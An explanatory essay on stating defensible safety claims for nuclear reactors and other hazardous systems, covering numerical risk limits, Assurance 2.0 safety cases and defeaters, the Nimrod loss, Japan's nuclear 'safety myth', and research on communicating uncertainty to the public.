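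Counting deaths also leaves out much of the harm. Radiation caused no early deaths at Fukushima, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, and some towns stayed empty for years. An accident like that would hardly count against the American limit for early deaths. The target for large early releases covers some of this harm, but a release that comes late enough for everyone to evacuate can still leave the land unusable. The objection to the American goals is correct on this point. Part 53 would allow a company to propose a measure that includes lost land, but does not require it.

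### Tuning the analysis to the limit

A numerical limit gives analysts a target, which they can meet by changing the analysis instead of the plant. The imaginary reactor with two diesel generators had a core damage frequency of 2.0 per million years, assuming that 5% of diesel failures disable both engines. If the limit were 1.8, an analyst could make the reactor pass by changing the 5% to 4%, which gives 1.75. There is so little evidence on common-cause failures that a reviewer would struggle to prove the 4% wrong.

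Limits can also affect designs in unwelcome ways. A draft of Part 53 would have required NRC approval for plant changes that reduced certain safety margins by 25%. The engineer Romney Duffey warned that a fixed threshold could discourage companies from building in or claiming generous margins, because these might expose them to more reviews later. The NRC accepted that a specific figure could cause problems, removed it from the rule and left the matter to guidance.

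Abolishing limits would not stop people from adjusting their estimates. NASA's managers had no legal limit to meet when they put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000. Limits also have good effects. For example, the designers of the Xe-100 had to consider a lower power to keep the fuel below its temperature limit. A regulator can make this adjustment harder by asking for the full range of uncertainty, having outsiders check the most important assumptions, and distrusting results that fall just within the limit. The five-yearly updates under Part 53 should expose optimistic figures for common failures. Rare failures are better addressed by requirements that apply whatever the calculations show, such as the ban on relying exclusively on one feature.

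Part 53 lets a company choose the risk measure as well as the analysis, which gives it another way to tune the result. A plant near a city might look better when judged by individual risk, and a remote plant when judged by total deaths. The NRC can prevent this by settling the measure before it sees the results, or by asking for both measures.

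## Stating a safety claim that can be defended

An owner whose calculations meet a numerical limit still has to show that they can be trusted. In Britain, and in several dangerous industries elsewhere, the owner does this with a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The idea dates from the 1970s, when engineers began to ask how a system's design, checks and tests combined to make it safe.

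### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case for a household boiler might begin with the claim that the boiler will burst less than once in 100,000 years of use. The context is a house with mains water where the boiler is serviced every year. The evidence includes test records for the relief valve, and the argument is the reasoning that links those records to the claim.

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak, for example because the manufacturer tested the valves only in soft water. The claim may still be true, but nobody has yet given a good reason to believe it. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim, such as a burst boiler.

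Bloomfield and Rushby propose Assurance 2.0 to make safety cases stricter. They want the conclusion of each step to follow necessarily from its premises. Suppose an engineer argues that a boiler will not burst because the valve, the thermostat and the seams are all sound. That follows only if nothing else can burst the boiler, an assumption that engineers often leave out. Bloomfield and Rushby would add it to the argument as a "side claim" that needs its own evidence. Without that evidence, the side claim stays in the diagram, where readers can see that it is unsupported. An absolute safety claim also depends on a complete list of possible failures, but it leaves that assumption unstated.

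They also want engineers to ask whether they would have seen the same evidence if the claim were false. One measure they describe compares the probability of the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with its probability if the claim is false:

[P(*e*|*c*) − P(*e*|¬*c*)] / [P(*e*|*c*) + P(*e*|¬*c*)]

Suppose a safe boiler has a 99% chance of passing a factory inspection and an unsafe one has a 90% chance. Dividing the difference between these chances by their sum gives 0.09/1.89, or about 0.05, so a pass is nearly worthless as evidence of safety. If an unsafe boiler had only a 10% chance of passing, the result would be about 0.82. Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend calculating such figures in most cases, because asking how likely an unsafe system would be to pass is often enough to expose weak evidence.

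They consider a case finished when its writers have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Small doubts may remain if somebody has examined and consciously accepted them. To make the search for doubts less one-sided, a separate team can write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. This team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater.

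Assurance 2.0 does not specify how small a doubt must be to be accepted, and leaves practitioners to decide which doubts are significant. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a claim that monitoring "detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day", with an unresolved defeater (a reason to doubt the claim). The developer can refute the defeater, change the system, or present the remaining doubt as a risk for somebody to accept. If the doubt is significant and nobody can remove or reduce it, the case has failed. The word "all" makes the developer's job much harder, since one missed attack would refute the claim.

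### How much confidence a case deserves

An argument that depends on many claims can be less certain than any one of them. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent claims and an assessor is 95% sure of each, the assessor should be only about 36% sure that all 20 are true (0.95²⁰). At 99% each, the figure is 82%. Even if the claims are not independent, Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule of adding the doubts, here 20 doubts of 1% each, gives at least 80%.

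Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review of 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety cases, which found that all of them could give implausible results. Another approach is to count defeaters, or objections to the case, so that a case with nine resolved out of ten scores 9|10. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. An author could raise the score by listing a few easy objections, and the one left unresolved might be the most important.

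Later work has concentrated on finding and recording doubts. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) develops automated checks on the meaning of an Assurance 2.0 case, but maintains that no single measurement can express confidence in it. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorted defeaters into seven broad categories because engineers had no standard way to look for them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) addresses how to characterise and manage them. Such lists should help reviewers catch mistakes other teams have made, but they offer less protection against new kinds of mistakes.

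### Rewriting an absolute claim

Suppose a brochure for a small reactor says, "This cooling system eliminates the possibility of failure." The reactor produces 300 megawatts of heat (all figures here are illustrative). If the grid fails, springs open two valves, though either one is enough. Steam from the reactor then flows into tubes in a tank of cold water, condenses and runs back by gravity.

The claim should first name the failure that the designers have removed, because removing it is a real achievement. The system has no pumps, so a pump losing power cannot stop it.

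The next step is to describe the mechanism, because this shows what the cooling depends on. Over the first three days, decay heat averages about 0.5% of full power, or 1.5 megawatts, which adds up to about 390 gigajoules. A tonne of water absorbs about 2.6 gigajoules as it warms from 30 °C and boils away, so the tank needs 150 tonnes, and it holds 200. Engineers can therefore claim 72 hours of cooling with a quarter of the water to spare, but somebody must eventually refill the tank.

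The calculation also makes the claim's assumptions explicit. The reactor must have been running at no more than 300 megawatts, and the control rods must have stopped the chain reaction. The cooling circuit must be intact, the tank must be full and cool, and nobody may close the valves. If the owner later raised the power by 40%, the tank would no longer last for 72 hours.

Even when all these conditions hold, the system can fail in several ways:

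| Cause of failure | Chance each time the grid fails |
|---|---|
| Both valves stick shut | 5 in 100,000 |
| The tank springs a leak | 3 in 100,000 |
| Gas collects in the tubes and keeps the steam out | 2 in 100,000 |
| Something nobody has thought of | ? |

The known causes add up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure each time the grid fails. If the grid fails 0.03 times a year, the cooling system will fail about 3 times in a million years. The analysts might be 90% sure that the true figure is between 0.6 and 15 failures per million years, but this range covers only the causes in the first three rows.

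The evidence behind these numbers varies in quality. The valve figure is based on the assumptions that each valve sticks once in 1,000 demands and that 5% of those failures disable both valves. Tests of 3,000 valve openings without a failure support the first assumption with 95% confidence, but the 5% is a judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that almost any system will eventually pass 3,000 tests if nobody counts the failures along the way, so the record must show 3,000 successes in a row and no other failures. For the gas, the designers have only 12 full trials of the cooling loop, all successful. Taken alone, these show little more than that the loop works three times out of four, so the much smaller figure in the table comes from calculation.

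Finally, the owner should say in advance what would overturn the claim. If each valve really sticks once in 1,000 times, four or more failures in the next 1,000 tests would happen only about 2% of the time. An owner who sets that limit beforehand will find it harder to explain the failures away. The complete claim might read:

> If the grid fails, rising steam and gravity should cool this reactor for 72 hours without electricity or operator action. This assumes that the reactor was running at 300 megawatts or less and has shut down, that its cooling circuit is intact, that the tank holds 200 tonnes of water at 30 °C or below, and that nobody closes the valves. From the causes we know of, we expect the system to fail about 3 times in a million years, and are 90% sure the figure is between 0.6 and 15. We based this estimate on valve tests, 12 trials and calculation. We will withdraw it if four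 valves stick in the next 1,000 tests, or if a trial removes less than 90% of the expected heat.

No vendor will print all that on a brochure cover, but it could print "designed to cool the reactor for three days without electricity", which is about as short as the original and tells a buyer more.

A bounded claim can also mislead if the company chooses conditions that exclude the most likely accidents. This claim, for example, excludes accidents in which operators close the valves. At Fukushima Daiichi, operators had closed a valve in a similar system shortly before the flood, for a good reason. The owner therefore needs evidence that each condition will hold and should estimate separately how often it won't.

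### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can have claims, evidence and an independent adviser and still be useless. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the British government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, had acted as independent adviser.

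Work on the Nimrod aircraft's safety case took nearly four years, ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance* quotes the inquiry's verdict that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

The missed dangers included a hot-air duct and the modification that allowed the aircraft to refuel in flight. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's conclusion that, with proper skill and care, the people who prepared the safety case would have identified and dealt with the fire risks, and the aircraft would not have been lost.

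Thirty years without such a fire is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the fleet had one such fire every 50 years on average, there would still be a 55% chance of 30 years without one. The years before the refuelling modification also provide no evidence about the safety of the modified design.

The assumption did most harm by turning the safety case into paperwork, because engineers who think they already know the answer have little reason to look for defeaters. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Lord Cullen, a judge who led several British accident inquiries, as saying that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". A countercase might have helped, because a team paid to show that the Nimrod was dangerous would have had good reason to ask where fuel could meet hot metal. But the project already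 had an independent adviser, so a second team would have been useful only if it had really tried to prove the aircraft unsafe.

### Japan's safety myth

The Japanese call the belief that their nuclear plants were already safe the "safety myth". Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority states that this belief had "critically impeded" efforts for nuclear safety before the Fukushima accident.

Officials had admitted in writing that their plants were not perfectly safe. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *Regulatory Guide for Reviewing Seismic Design of Nuclear Power Reactor Facilities* (2006) accepted that an earthquake could shake a plant harder than its designers had assumed. It called the resulting danger of a large release or harmful exposure "Residual Risk". Designers and operators were to make every effort to keep this risk as low as practically possible, during design and afterwards.

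Hirano (2011), who had worked on Japan's measures against severe accidents, explains in *The Circumstances of Severe Accident Measure Implementation and “The Residual Risk”* that the previous guidelines had assumed that no earthquake would exceed the strongest one in the design. The new clause appeared only in the commentary, but Hirano notes that court precedents often made such commentary as binding as the main text.

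The day after the guide came out, the government's nuclear safety agency ordered companies to recheck their plants against earthquakes and tsunamis first and calculate the residual risk later. The first stage took much longer than planned, partly because an earthquake shook TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant far harder than its design allowed for. When Hirano wrote, some months after the Fukushima accident, no company had reported on its residual risk, and most of the interim reports had left out tsunamis. The guide had correctly admitted that some risk remained, but nobody had added pumps, doors or cables in response.

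TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) describes how the company finished a set of measures against severe accidents in 2002 and then largely stopped, because its managers thought the plants were safe enough. The industry's federation, which included TEPCO, strongly opposed making such measures a legal requirement. It feared expensive demands from regulators and worried that new rules would help residents who were suing to cancel another plant's permit.

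These fears arose because the companies had already told people that their plants were perfectly safe, so adding a safety device meant explaining what had been wrong before. TEPCO believed that acknowledging a need for severe-accident measures would make it very difficult to explain that its existing plants were sufficiently safe. After a flood knocked out power at the Blayais plant in France in 1999, TEPCO's staff examined the cause and confirmed that Japanese designs allowed for severe tsunamis, but they paid little attention to how easily a flood could cut off all the power. They worried that admitting a flood could exceed the design could lead to a long shutdown or the loss of a plant's permit.

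By November 2010, TEPCO's nuclear risk committee had listed severe accidents as a regulatory risk, because officials might demand costly equipment and lawsuits might be revived. The committee had no scenario in which a severe accident happened. The company-wide risk committee accepted the list in February 2011, a month before the tsunami.

The safety myth was only one cause. Managers were also under strong pressure to keep the reactors running, and watertight battery rooms did not increase output. The government Investigation Committee's *VI. Wrap-up and Recommendations* found that both TEPCO and the safety agency had prepared insufficiently for tsunamis and severe accidents. TEPCO wrote its own account after critics had called an earlier report self-justifying, so it had reason to sound contrite, but it had little to gain by inventing evidence that it put concerns about lawsuits and costs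 ahead of safety.

TEPCO's communications policy started from the principle that nuclear power is dangerous and therefore needs control, and the company had not planned to tell the public that its plants were perfectly safe. Staff had a script, but the company preferred not to volunteer specific risks, so visitors heard mainly about the safety measures. In 2001 the power companies aimed to bring a million people to their plants, and many employees from other departments helped as guides. Some later said they regretted telling visitors that the plants were "absolutely safe". TEPCO has since adopted the principle that "there is no absolute safety (zero risk) in nuclear", and planned to appoint specialists to explain the risks.

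A private inquiry published ten years after the Fukushima accident put part of the blame on regulation. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) describes a "homework style", in which officials set requirements for the events they can foresee and companies treat meeting them as the goal. Once they had met the requirements, companies believed they had achieved safety, and offered the public "peace of mind". Meeting every requirement supports only a claim about the events officials could foresee, but companies and officials in Japan claimed safety without that limit.

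### Judgements presented as calculations

The sociologist John Downer (2013) argues in *Disowning Fukushima* that the problem extends well beyond Japan. He says that nuclear institutions present uncertain judgements as objective calculations. Specialists discuss the weaknesses of risk assessments among themselves, but ministers and the public mostly hear the result. He cites the manufacturer Areva, which calculated that its EPR reactor would suffer core damage once in 1.6 million years and described the chance of a core melt as "infinitesimal".

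He also describes how experts keep their credibility after an accident:

| What experts say after an accident | Downer's reply |
|---|---|
| The tsunami was larger than the plant's design assumed. | Choosing that assumption was part of the assessment. |
| It could not happen with our reactors. | American authorities had approved the same design. |
| People broke the rules. | People always break some rules, so an assessment should allow for it. |
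| We have fixed the problem. | Nobody knows how many others remain. |

The second of these explanations has an embarrassing history. In 1983, the head of the IAEA's safety division wrote that a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island was "practically impossible" in the Soviet reactor type that exploded at Chernobyl three years later. Western experts then treated Chernobyl as a Soviet problem.

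Downer concludes that a figure of one in a million is not useful if there is an unknown but meaningful chance that it is completely wrong. He is right about the total risk, as the argument of Ord and colleagues also implies, though the calculations remain useful for comparing repairs. But he exaggerates when he writes that they allow policymakers to treat accidents as events that will not happen, because regulators require containment buildings and evacuation plans, even if the plans are sometimes poor. American studies have also published wide ranges for their figures for decades, so not all experts hide the uncertainty.

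In related work, Downer suggests tempering accusations of deception against the people involved, because knowledge about complex systems is ambiguous. An engineer can sincerely believe a figure that rests on a doubtful model.

### The case for firm statements

Regulators can reasonably reply to Downer that they must either license a reactor or refuse, and that people nearby must decide whether to buy a house or, during an accident, whether to leave it. An official who lists every uncertainty may not help them decide. In its 2004 advice on talking to the public, which Downer quotes, the NRC told staff to avoid phrases such as "I cannot guarantee" because they add to outrage by making people feel helpless.

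That advice rightly discourages noncommittal answers to frightened people, but a decision can be firm even when the estimate behind it is uncertain. An official can say, "We have allowed this reactor to run. We think a serious release is very unlikely, we have a plan in case we are wrong, and we will shut it down if the valves fail their tests." This gives people something to act on without guaranteeing safety. In an emergency, officials can tell people to leave immediately without giving a probability.

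Fear of losing trust can also cause direct harm. Downer cites a Japanese minister's 2012 testimony that the country's nuclear regulator had rejected international disaster response standards because adopting them "would undermine public trust".

Experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty usually reduces trust less than officials fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Some participants saw a plain figure on a subject such as immigration, and others saw the figure with a range or a verbal warning that it was uncertain. Those shown the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, mostly when the warning was in words. This supports giving a range, such as "between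 0.6 and 15 in a million years", rather than a vague remark that nothing is certain.

In an older American study closer to industrial safety, Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic's *Presenting uncertainty in health risk assessment* (1995), people in Oregon read invented news stories about environmental hazards. When an agency discussed the uncertainty in its estimates, some readers took this as a sign of honesty and others of incompetence. Readers also tended to find a risk of one in a million less believable than one in a thousand, so a very low number may not reassure them.

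A firm statement can reduce trust more than a qualified one if contrary evidence appears later. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Eleonore Batteux and colleagues gave 328 British adults either a confident government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked or one that admitted uncertainty, then showed them all conflicting information. Trust in the government and willingness to be vaccinated both fell further among those who had read the confident version. The difference was modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and participants read the conflicting information only minutes after the announcement. None of these experiments tested people who had relied on a promise of safety for decades, as people living near a reactor might.
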